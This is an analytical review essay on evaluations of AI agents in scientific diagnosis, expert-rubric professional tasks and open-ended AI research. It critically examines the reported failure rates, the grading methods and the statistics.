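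In one trace, the agent noticed evidence against its answer and submitted the answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a compound from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms are in each kind of position. It suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogens, but the matching signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that "Simulations are approximations and can have errors". A simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure, so simulation error does not explain the mismatch.

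The table shows how many traces contained each pattern at least once.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

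### How much the percentages show

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that the agents ignored. Each task allowed the agent 20 to 40 calls to the model. An agent that obtained 20 results and had a 95% chance of using each one would still have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of leaving at least one unused.

The labelling rules also raised the count. Every tool output counted as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file had been saved. The labeller had instructions to leave out uncertain links, and with only 20 messages in view, it could miss a result that the agent used much later. This may explain why the rate was higher for the known procedures (82%) than for the tasks that required hypotheses (60%), and why Claude, which performed best and made the most tool calls, appears to have ignored evidence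 more often than GPT-OSS-120B.

Some of the unused results were important. In one trace, the agent obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, then guessed at structures one by one without using the list. The paper's example of an untested claim is less serious. The agent inferred from one spectrum that a compound contained an acetyl group, then asked for the compound's mass. A chemist might well do the same and test a complete structure later.

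The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. Unresolved contradictions, as in the ester case, are a clearer sign of poor reasoning. They appeared in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the traces. They agreed with the labeller on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. Kappa between the experts was only 0.07, because they marked nearly every label as correct. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version of kappa, which came to 0.85. With two possible verdicts, this is twice the raw agreement minus one (2 × 0.926 − 1), so it adds no information to the raw percentage. The experts were reviewing labels and links that the model had already produced, which is a poor way to find missing links, and the count of ignored evidence depends on those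 missing links.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the models under study, although its labels did not make its own traces look especially good. A passage in the paper's appendix puts revision after contrary evidence at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table it cites gives 41% and 21%. The study is good evidence that these failures were common in these models, but its exact percentages depend heavily on the labelling method.

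### An attempt at repair

The researchers also tested whether a good start would help. They collected traces of successful and failed attempts at the same task and replayed part of one at the beginning of a new attempt. The software ran each tool call again, so the agent took over from a real intermediate state, with no indication that the earlier steps came from another attempt. Some agents received only the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two.

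Giving the agent one or two successful steps improved its results on known procedures, such as training a model to predict material properties. On the compound and ion tasks, a successful start made little or no difference, and success rose sharply only when the agent received almost the whole solution. Without help, agents had less than a 10% chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a hypothesis-driven task (pass^4).

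Failed traces had a larger effect. When agents took over near the end of a failed attempt, they succeeded at most 12% of the time in the compound and ion tasks, but at least 40% of the time in the property-prediction task. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that earlier errors strongly anchor the agent. That is plausible, though agents in the ion task also had less sample left to work with, because the replay had used up some of a limited supply.

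The abstract goes further, reporting that the poor reasoning persisted even when agents received nearly complete successful traces. But the experiment measured how often agents succeeded, which did increase with these traces. It did not show whether the agents handled evidence any better.

The claim that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem is also too strong. In the researchers' statistical model, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two minimal scaffolds and deliberately left out more elaborate ones. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent told only to plan its work never explicitly updated a belief in response to evidence. With a protocol that tied every change of belief to a particular result, the agent completed the whole cycle, including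 these updates. The protocol changed the agent's behaviour, although the revisions it recorded could still be wrong.

Ríos-García and colleagues write that the agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task as a human practitioner would, but they compared the agents only with one another. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that agents often changed several variables at once and read new evidence as support for their first hypothesis. It notes that education researchers have also reported both habits in human learners, and that structured guidance helped the agents as it helps people.

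### Systems with a hidden fault

In a real laboratory, it is often unclear whether a result should have changed a scientist's mind. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having agents study invented systems. Each was a network of 20 genes with three external signals and three measurable readouts. The names were made up, so an agent could not rely on what it already knew about biology.

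The activity of each gene, between 0 and 1, depends on the other genes:

activity of gene i = σ(β × (Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + noise

Here sⱼ is the activity of gene j, and wᵢⱼ is positive if gene j activates gene i and negative if it inhibits it. cᵢ is the effect of the signals on gene i, and bᵢ is gene i's own tendency to be active. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply that value changes with the total. The program repeats the calculation until the activities settle. The agents never saw the formula or the weights.

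Each system had one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, blocking or boosting genes or switching on signals. It then had to commit to a diagnosis before it could try a repair, so it could not find a repair by trial and error and work backwards to the cause. It learned whether the diagnosis was right only at the end of the session.

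The table gives average scores on 20 systems of medium difficulty. A diagnosis that named the right gene or signal but the wrong type of fault earned half marks.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Abnormal readouts restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
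| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because several genes affect the same readout. *LUCA* (2026), the same researchers' paper on the test environment, describes one such session. Opus 4.6 blocked genes in groups of five, found two groups that affected the abnormal readout, and then tested single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. It blocked G012, and every readout returned to normal. In fact, G018 was stuck low, and blocking G012 had compensated for it. The successful repair would have looked like confirmation of the diagnosis to anyone who didn't know the real fault.

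Some gap between the two scores is expected, because there may be many ways to restore a readout but only one right diagnosis among 43 possible faults (20 genes stuck high or low, plus three signals). The simple program in the table restored 70% of the abnormal readouts with almost no ability to diagnose. Opus's 55% is far better than guessing, although with only 20 systems the true figure could plausibly be from about 31% to 79%. The figures may also change, because the researchers have since fixed software faults that affected some of the results in *LUCA*.

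### Why the diagnoses were wrong

Gogleva and colleagues considered possible explanations one at a time, starting with too little exploration. Across 60 systems of all difficulties, Opus and Sonnet tested every gene in nearly every session but named the exact fault only 53% and 40% of the time. GPT-5.1 tested 91% of the genes and diagnosed 15% of the faults, while GPT-4.1 tested only 40% of the genes but diagnosed 28% of the faults. More exploration therefore did not reliably improve diagnosis. GPT-4o is a possible exception, since it ran only about seven experiments per session and had the lowest accuracy.

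The evidence may not have existed, because two faults can produce the same abnormal readouts and some pairs might be impossible to tell apart. To check, the researchers simulated every possible fault in each system and kept those whose initial readouts matched the true fault's to within 0.10. They then simulated every available experiment for each of these look-alikes. An experiment counted as discriminating if its simulated results for the true fault and the look-alike differed by more than 0.10 on at least one readout.

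| Type of system | Number | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No look-alike faults | 14 | 31% |
| Look-alikes that experiments could rule out | 39 | 30% |
| Look-alikes that no experiment could rule out | 7 | 12% |

The agents were right 30% of the time in the 39 systems where experiments could determine the right answer, so missing evidence can explain only a few of the failures.

The agents obtained discriminating evidence in 91% of the relevant sessions, so they usually had it on record when they gave their diagnosis. This was not necessarily the result of good planning. About 12 of the 63 available experiments were discriminating in a typical system, so ten chosen at random would include at least one about 90% of the time.

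The agents also failed to use some of the evidence they had. For example, if a signal is already stuck on, switching it on should change nothing. *LUCA* reports 56 sessions on systems with such a fault. The agents tried switching the signal on before committing to an answer in 36 of them, yet only one of the 56 sessions earned any marks for diagnosis, and it earned half marks. The result can be ambiguous, since a signal with little effect on the readouts would also change nothing, but the agents should still have considered the signal a possible cause.

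### Three results against a diagnosis

In one session, the agent ran three experiments on gene G008. Each time, the readout was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce, but the agent still concluded that the fault was in G008.

None of the three results was decisive by itself, because the two predictions never differed by more than 0.10. But if each result were three times as likely under the true fault as under a fault in G008, and the three were independent, together they would favour the true fault by 27 to 1. However, the agent did not have the predictions and would have had to work them out from its other experiments.

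After committing to a diagnosis, the agent ran an experiment that did distinguish between the two faults. If G008 were faulty, the readout should have been 0.79, but it was 0.60. The rules no longer allowed a new diagnosis. The agent's mistake was partly one of timing, because it committed while the evidence against its answer was still weak, when it could have run this experiment first.

### Reading evidence and working out what it means

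Gogleva and colleagues gave the models parts of the task separately to locate the failure more precisely. In the easiest version, a model saw two possible faults, the readout expected from each and the actual result, and had to say which fault the result supported. Six of the seven models were right every time, and DeepSeek V3 was right 97% of the time. When the result contradicted a hypothesis the researchers had assigned, the models revised the hypothesis at least 94% of the time. They were much worse at recognising results that could not settle the question. They answered "undetermined" for only 30% to 53% of these and usually gave a definite answer for the rest.

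The models then read complete records of 43 investigations, with about 22 experiments in each. Almost all the records came from Opus's sessions. In one version, the prompt listed the two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment. A harder version left out the predictions, and an open version left out the two faults as well. The last column of the table shows how often each model had diagnosed the same 43 systems after its own investigation.

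| Model | Two faults, with predictions | Two faults, no predictions | Open diagnosis | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

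With the predictions, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time, so they could find the decisive result in a long record. Without them, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%, and guessing would score 50%. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to predict what results each possible cause would produce. The results were much the same with records from Qwen's sessions.

The table also qualifies the earlier finding about exploration. Opus and Sonnet did about as well with the replayed records as in their own investigations. The other five did much better with the replayed records, with GPT-5.1 rising from 12% to 42%, so weak investigations were probably part of their problem. Oddly, Qwen did better at naming the fault from scratch than at choosing between two options that included it.

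Two other factors may help explain the fall in accuracy without the predictions. The models had to answer in at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to work through 22 experiments under two hypotheses. More space might have helped, although Opus had more room in its own sessions and did no better. Some errors may also have been unavoidable because the record contains too little information to determine the answer. The researchers' simulator had every weight in the network, while a model had to infer them, and *LUCA* acknowledges that several different networks can fit the same results.

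### Testing a cause in both directions

Gogleva and colleagues found one clear difference between successful and failed investigations. In the successful ones, the agent had far more often tested the gene that was the true cause by both lowering and raising its activity.

Suppose a gene is stuck high. Blocking it may restore the readout, but so may blocking several other genes, as happened with G012. Boosting it should change little because it is already at its maximum, whereas boosting a normal gene will often move the readouts. Together, the two results point to a stuck gene much more clearly than either does alone.

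But this is only a correlation. An agent may test a gene in both directions because it already suspects that gene, so the extra test may reflect progress toward the diagnosis rather than cause it. Comparisons between models don't support a general rule either. Opus tested the smallest share of its targets in both directions (20%) and was the best at diagnosis, while DeepSeek tested the largest share (43%) and diagnosed 22% of the faults. A program that systematically blocked and boosted genes, and that knew the form of the equation, scored only 10% for diagnosis on the medium systems. To find out whether testing in both directions helps, researchers would need to require some agents to do it and compare their diagnoses with those of the rest.

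### Invented systems and real science

Ríos-García and colleagues also knew the right answers to their tasks, but they did not know what the agent should have concluded from each result. They had to infer from the text whether the agent had used a result, and an agent can use evidence without mentioning it. Gogleva and colleagues could calculate how strongly each experiment favoured one fault over another, and a program did all the scoring. Their evidence that agents misuse results is therefore stronger, although it comes from a much narrower task.

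An invented network leaves out much of what makes real research difficult. Each system had exactly one fault from a short list of types, and the agent worked through it in a single session. The systems also could not oscillate or settle into several different states, as real biological systems can. Prior knowledge played no part. In real research it can rule out absurd explanations, but it can also outweigh the data, as it did when Zhang and Li reversed the data files. Gogleva and colleagues state that their results do not show how often such failures occur in real biology.

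*Position* (Eulig, 2026) found a similar gap between result and explanation in physics. It studied 28 runs in which coding agents tried to make discoveries in a simulation. In seven, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it was incorrect and failed when conditions changed. A repair made without a correct diagnosis carries the same risk. Blocking G012 worked in that network, but the agent's explanation was not a reliable guide to what would work in another.

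Newer models also read evidence well but still have trouble judging how much weight to give it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on hypotheses from published biological data, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related results and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. On average, supporting results raised their estimates and contrary results lowered them.

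The probabilities themselves were poor. Igoe and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and because half of the hypotheses were true, answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that. Their probabilities were too low overall, and the models tested tended to change their probabilities by more than the evidence justified. Qwen3-30B, an open model, scored 0.18 after training on this kind of judgement. This fits Ríos-García and colleagues' view that training needs to target reasoning, but the gain was partly specific to the subject. In a field it had not been trained on, the model still gave probabilities on a sensible scale but was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

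## Open-ended professional work marked against expert checklists

Each invented gene network had one right diagnosis, which a program could check. Work such as a court judgment or tax advice has no such answer key, so researchers mark it against rubrics written by experts.

### From a task to a score

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe how Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built a large public test of this kind for finance and law. They had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions, based on their own work or on what clients ask them. For each question, the expert also wrote 10 to 30 criteria, making 19,356 in all. Each criterion is a statement about the answer that a grader can mark true or false. It has a weight, from +10 for something the answer cannot do without to −10 for a severe error. A second expert reviewed and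 edited the work, and independent experts later judged 93.9% of the criteria to be valid. The score for one answer is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of the answer) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A high score can hide a serious failure. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its test of finance and healthcare work. A fund administrator is about to send a new client its first reports and asks whether anything should stop the reports from going out. They value one shareholding at $26 million instead of about $260,000, because someone entered a share price in South African cents as rand.

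The rubric for this task has 20 equally weighted criteria. An answer could find the mistake, calculate its size and handle every other price correctly, but then advise releasing the reports as soon as someone confirms which unit the price is in. It would fail only the criterion that requires holding the reports until the fund corrects the price, so it would score 95%. The client could then receive reports that overstate the holding by $25.7 million.

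Giving the most important criterion more weight may not lower the score much. Suppose the release criterion had a weight of 10 and the other 19 had an average weight of 5. The same answer would score 95 ÷ 105, or 90%. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for letting the uncorrected reports go out, the answer would still score 81%. For one error to decide the result, the tester needs a stricter rule. This could be the all-pass rate, which Finley and colleagues use as their main measure, or a gate, which reduces the whole score to zero if the answer fails a particular condition.

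### Finance and law questions

When Scale AI released PRBench in November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. The paper's abstract gives lower scores, 0.39 and 0.37, because it reports results on the "hard" subsets, the half of the tasks on which the tested models had scored lowest.

The top scores have since risen. In early December 2026, Scale Labs, which publishes the results, listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in law with 61.2%. In October, it also listed the model first in finance, with 59.5%. These figures appear to cover all the tasks, because GPT-5 Pro's law score on the same list, 49.9%, matches the original top score on the full set. If so, the best scores rose by about 9 points in finance and 11 in law within a year. The scores are shares of the available points, so 61% does not mean that 39% of the answers were wrong.

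Newer models do not always do better. GPT-6.2 Astra, which led *Humanity's First Exam*, scores 43.1% in law, less than GPT-5 Pro from 2025. One possible reason is that a long checklist favours answers that cover more points, so a brief answer loses marks even if it gets the main issue right. But longer answers don't always score higher. In the original tests, three models wrote nearly twice as much as the top-scoring one.

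A language model, o4-mini, grades the answers. It scores only 38.1% on the law questions itself, but checking an answer against a written criterion is easier than answering the question. On 101 tasks, it agreed with experts (kappa of 0.60) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.59), though at that level two careful graders still differ on many criteria. The test used answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how well o4-mini grades the current leading models.

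Akyürek and colleagues name three failures: inaccurate judgements, incomplete reasoning and a lack of transparency about how the model reached its result. They also write that models frequently reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A rubric score is only partial evidence that a right answer came from flawed reasoning, because an answer that leaves out a formula fails the criterion for showing it whether the model calculated the figure wrongly, guessed it or didn't show its working.

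Some criteria also reflect one expert's idea of a thorough answer. A sample question asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. Defining the ratio correctly earns 10 points, and so does giving at least three numerical warning signs. An answer with only two good warning signs therefore loses 10 points, the same as one that gets the definition wrong.

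### A judgment for the Polish appeal chamber

In *PRBench*, the experts wrote the criteria and a model did the grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam for lawyers seeking to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The exam consists of a multiple-choice test and a written judgment on a set case, and the official committee marked the models' work, as it does for human candidates. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search the law and past rulings.

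GPT-4.1 got 74% on the multiple-choice test but 37 of 100 points for its written judgment. Claude 4 Sonnet got 30 points for its judgment, and Bielik, a small Polish model, got 8. Passing required at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the judgments, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Part of the mark (maximum) | GPT-4.1: examiners | GPT-4.1: GPT-4o | Claude: examiners | Claude: GPT-4o | Bielik: examiners | Bielik: GPT-4o |
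|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The zeros for legal provisions do not mean that every citation was false. GPT-4.1 and Bielik cited mainly the provisions that the exam question had already named, so the examiners had little legal analysis to mark. GPT-4.1 also cited past rulings that did not fit and discussed a legal problem that the facts did not contain. Claude misapplied several provisions and cited some that do not exist, but its decision on the appeal was largely correct.

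The judgments written by GPT-4.1 and Claude looked so authentic that, at first glance, even the examiners took them for legally valid work. Karp and colleagues call this "deceptive plausibility" and warn that it could mislead people without legal training. Their claim that the models did exceptionally well on language is too generous, since the two better models scored 7 out of 10 for language and the examiners found their reasoning hard to follow.

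The paper's account of the errors is partly inconsistent. It faults Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed only one. Both models had the same case, so at least one criticism must be wrong. The mistake would not have changed the marks for legal provisions, but it shows that the expert record can contain errors too.

GPT-4o was a far worse judge here than o4-mini was on PRBench. It gave all three models 28 of 30 for their use of the law and put Bielik only 5 points behind the leader, while the examiners put it 29 points behind. One likely reason is that the PRBench judge checks one narrow statement at a time, whereas GPT-4o had to score a broad quality out of 30, namely whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable law. GPT-4o was also an older model. The comparison covers only three answers to a single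 case. The three models tested date from 2025, so their marks are poor evidence of how current models would do.

### Style and reasoning in clinical answers

A newer medical study found an even sharper contrast between presentation and content. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases written by clinicians. The rubrics had 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Every model met all the style criteria and 87.5% of those for following instructions. But Gemini met 28.5% of the reasoning criteria, GPT 30.9% and Claude 42.3%.

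In one case, a patient had been admitted with heart failure. BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, had since fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence that the patient no longer had too much fluid in the body. All three models kept to the admission diagnosis and did not treat the fall as evidence against it.

However, the way the researchers chose the cases exaggerates the contrast. They kept a case only if the three models' average score on it was below 0.60. Because 123 criteria concerned reasoning, eight concerned instructions and five concerned style, a case could hardly score that low unless the models did badly on the reasoning. This would have excluded cases in which the models both wrote and reasoned well. The perfect style score also rests on only five criteria.

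Ismail and colleagues' main conclusion is that the models reverse clinical priorities, meeting the trivial criteria and missing the critical ones. The full results support this only in part:

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

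The models did about as badly on criteria weighted 3 and 4 as on the critical ones. The reversal depends on the 11 lowest-weighted criteria, many of which were probably easier to meet.

Every model missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of those 55 came from a single case, about a woman expecting twins who had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Without this case, the share that every model missed falls from 51% to 31% (22 of 70).

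The central issue in that case was labetalol, a drug that lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways. The models ruled it out because of the asthma. The clinicians wanted them to call it a relative contraindication, meaning a risk to weigh against the benefit, and to assess how severe and well controlled the asthma was. The criticism of the reasoning is fair, but the models' caution would not be unusual in practice. In a study that Ismail and colleagues cite, only 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug intravenously around delivery. This one disputed decision may have made the models fail many criteria at once, since a plan that avoids labetalol cannot also describe how to use it safely.

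The three models also marked the answers, and each agreed with the clinicians on 93% to 95% of the criteria. The answers met only about 38% of the criteria, so marking every one "not met" would have produced about 62% agreement. When at least two models disagreed with a clinician, the clinician rechecked that criterion, which may have raised the final agreement.

### Careful analysis of the wrong facts

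The tasks in *DAYJOB* are closer to ordinary office work, where part of the job is noticing what a request leaves out. An agent gets a short message, like one from a colleague, and a folder of records, most of them PDFs. Some are irrelevant or out of date, and some contradict one another.

GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt at the fund-report task shows how a rubric can mark a right conclusion separately from the reasons for it. The agent found two smaller pricing mistakes, with a net effect of $132,000, and advised holding the reports. It did not question the share price and wrote, "No other release blocker was identified." The advice to hold was right, and an answer key with only "hold" and "send" would have given it full credit. But an administrator who followed the memo would have corrected the two smaller mistakes and then sent out the reports with the larger error in the share price.

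In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max compared the cost of processing cheques in-house with the cost of outsourcing it. It counted electronic payments, such as payroll and taxes, as printed cheques, which gave 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of the true 138. It therefore recommended outsourcing, although in-house processing costs less at the true volume. A reader who checked only the cost comparison would not have found the miscount.

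Sometimes the agent notices a problem and then disregards it. An urgent-care clinician asked for a reading of the laboratory results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial weakness. The chart also recorded neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which together could point to a tear in a neck artery, a condition that can cause a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that the cause could lie in the blood vessels. It then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found the discharge reasonable. A Grok model given the same record recommended holding the patient for emergency tests.

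Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting every criterion in 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. It met at least 90% of the criteria in 62.4% and 58.3% of attempts, respectively. Finley and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training material and the work of human experts to AI developers. Like Scale AI, the company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models still need expert help. Surge AI has published all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the 80 finance tasks, so outsiders can check most of them. It chose which failures to describe, so the cases above give little indication of how often each kind occurs.

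### A tax deadline that the client did not ask about

In October 2026, Surge AI extended the test to tax with *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026). The paper opens with Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this condition on either date.

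The response did not tell Anna when she would stop meeting the two-year residence requirement. For a sale at the end of August 2027, the five-year period begins at the end of August 2022, and she lived in the home for exactly two of those years. If she sold any later, she would have less than two years in the period and could lose the whole exclusion. OpenAI's Astra left out this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus included it in all five.

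Every statement in the answer was true, so a check for false claims would have found nothing. The omission is less serious than a wrong recommendation, because Anna asked about two dates and both were safe. It would hurt her only if the sale slipped more than seven months past January. But house sales fall through, and a good adviser would mention a deadline that could cost the client this much. A rubric can detect such an omission because its author decided in advance that the answer should include the deadline.

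When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate. Surge AI presents this as a plan built on an assumption the agent had not verified.

The best model on the 50 tax tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (9.6%) and Opus 5.5 (9.2%). If each model made five attempts at every task, as in Anna's case, the first and third differ by only four passes out of 250. The pass mark was 95% of the criteria, lower than the 100% used for the main healthcare and finance results, so the tax tasks were probably harder for the agents. The 95% pass mark also creates the same problem as in the fund reports, because on a rubric with 20 or more criteria, an answer could omit Anna's deadline and still pass.

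### Other reasons for a low score

A rubric can show which required point is missing from a piece of work, but it is less good at showing why, because the agent may have reasoned wrongly or never finished. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks from professionals in 55 fields and published results for about 150 of them. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0%.

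Running out of time explains few of the failures, since only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Partly correct work explains more. On the easiest group of tasks, Codex got full marks in 38.1% of cases and had an average score of 64.7%. The average score of its failed attempts must therefore have been about

(64.7 − 38.1) ÷ (100 − 38.1) = 43%

It never got full marks on the hardest group, and its average score there was 11.2%. These averages can understate how much an agent did, because many tasks give an otherwise good file zero if it fails a required check.

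The researchers also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. They attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, and concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge. This suggests that most of the failures involved more than unfinished work, although a wrong approach does not always produce a plausible answer. The agents often wrote makeshift scripts instead of using the specialised software the task called for, and an expert might see at once that the result was unusable.

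Grading errors also lower strict scores. The typical *DAYJOB* task has about 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if the judge accepts every one. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion, a perfect answer would pass only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The judge could also pass faulty work, but only by wrongly accepting every criterion that the work failed.

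Neither *PRBench* nor *DAYJOB* reports how professionals score on the same tasks, so a pass rate of 24% doesn't show that an agent is worse than the person who would otherwise do the work. A finance professional given the same folder and short message might also miss one point in 50 and fail. Some of the agents' failures are still bad by any standard, such as leaving a $25.7 million error in a client's reports. To compare agents with professionals, researchers would need to give both the same tasks and have graders mark the work without knowing who wrote it.

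## Research results and proofs judged by specialists

To write a rubric, an expert has to know in advance what a good answer contains. For original research, this means someone must already have done the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recruited researchers who had done such work for what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's attempt as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

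### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data stop resembling the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper's question, $3,000 for running costs, further credit for GPUs and full web access.

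The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the data-shift paper got 1.

The reviewers criticised the choice of data, the writing and the reasoning. For the data-shift question, the agent looked inside the model for a signal that would reveal a shift, tried several candidates without success, and concluded that no such signal was available. The experiments had ruled out only the signals it tried. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

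The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days making its negative result more thorough. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on one method after five hours. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so these early failures were weak grounds for dropping an idea. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

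Kirgis and colleagues call this poor backtracking. The agents reran experiments and added checks but never restarted the project, although they could have handed the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They gave up hypotheses too easily and then stayed with the conclusion that nothing worked, whereas agents in the laboratory tasks described earlier often kept a hypothesis despite contrary results.

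A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts over 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' objections, including that the agents had drawn a general claim from six failed statistics. But it listed these objections among many minor points, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI reviewer might have rejected a good paper too, so it may not have recognised bad research.

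Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had their own preferred approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. A repeat of the data-shift task with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults.

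The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents were much weaker at deciding what a disappointing result meant and what to do next. The agents' papers were too badly written to mislead a specialist, so they are better evidence of poor research judgement than of plausible but wrong answers.

### Gains from random variation

The research group Epoch AI ran a test with a clearer measure of success (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each agent had to invent a method for further training a language model and was scored on how well the method worked. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and could not go online. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

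On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the comparison used similar training times and only the legitimate part of the method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

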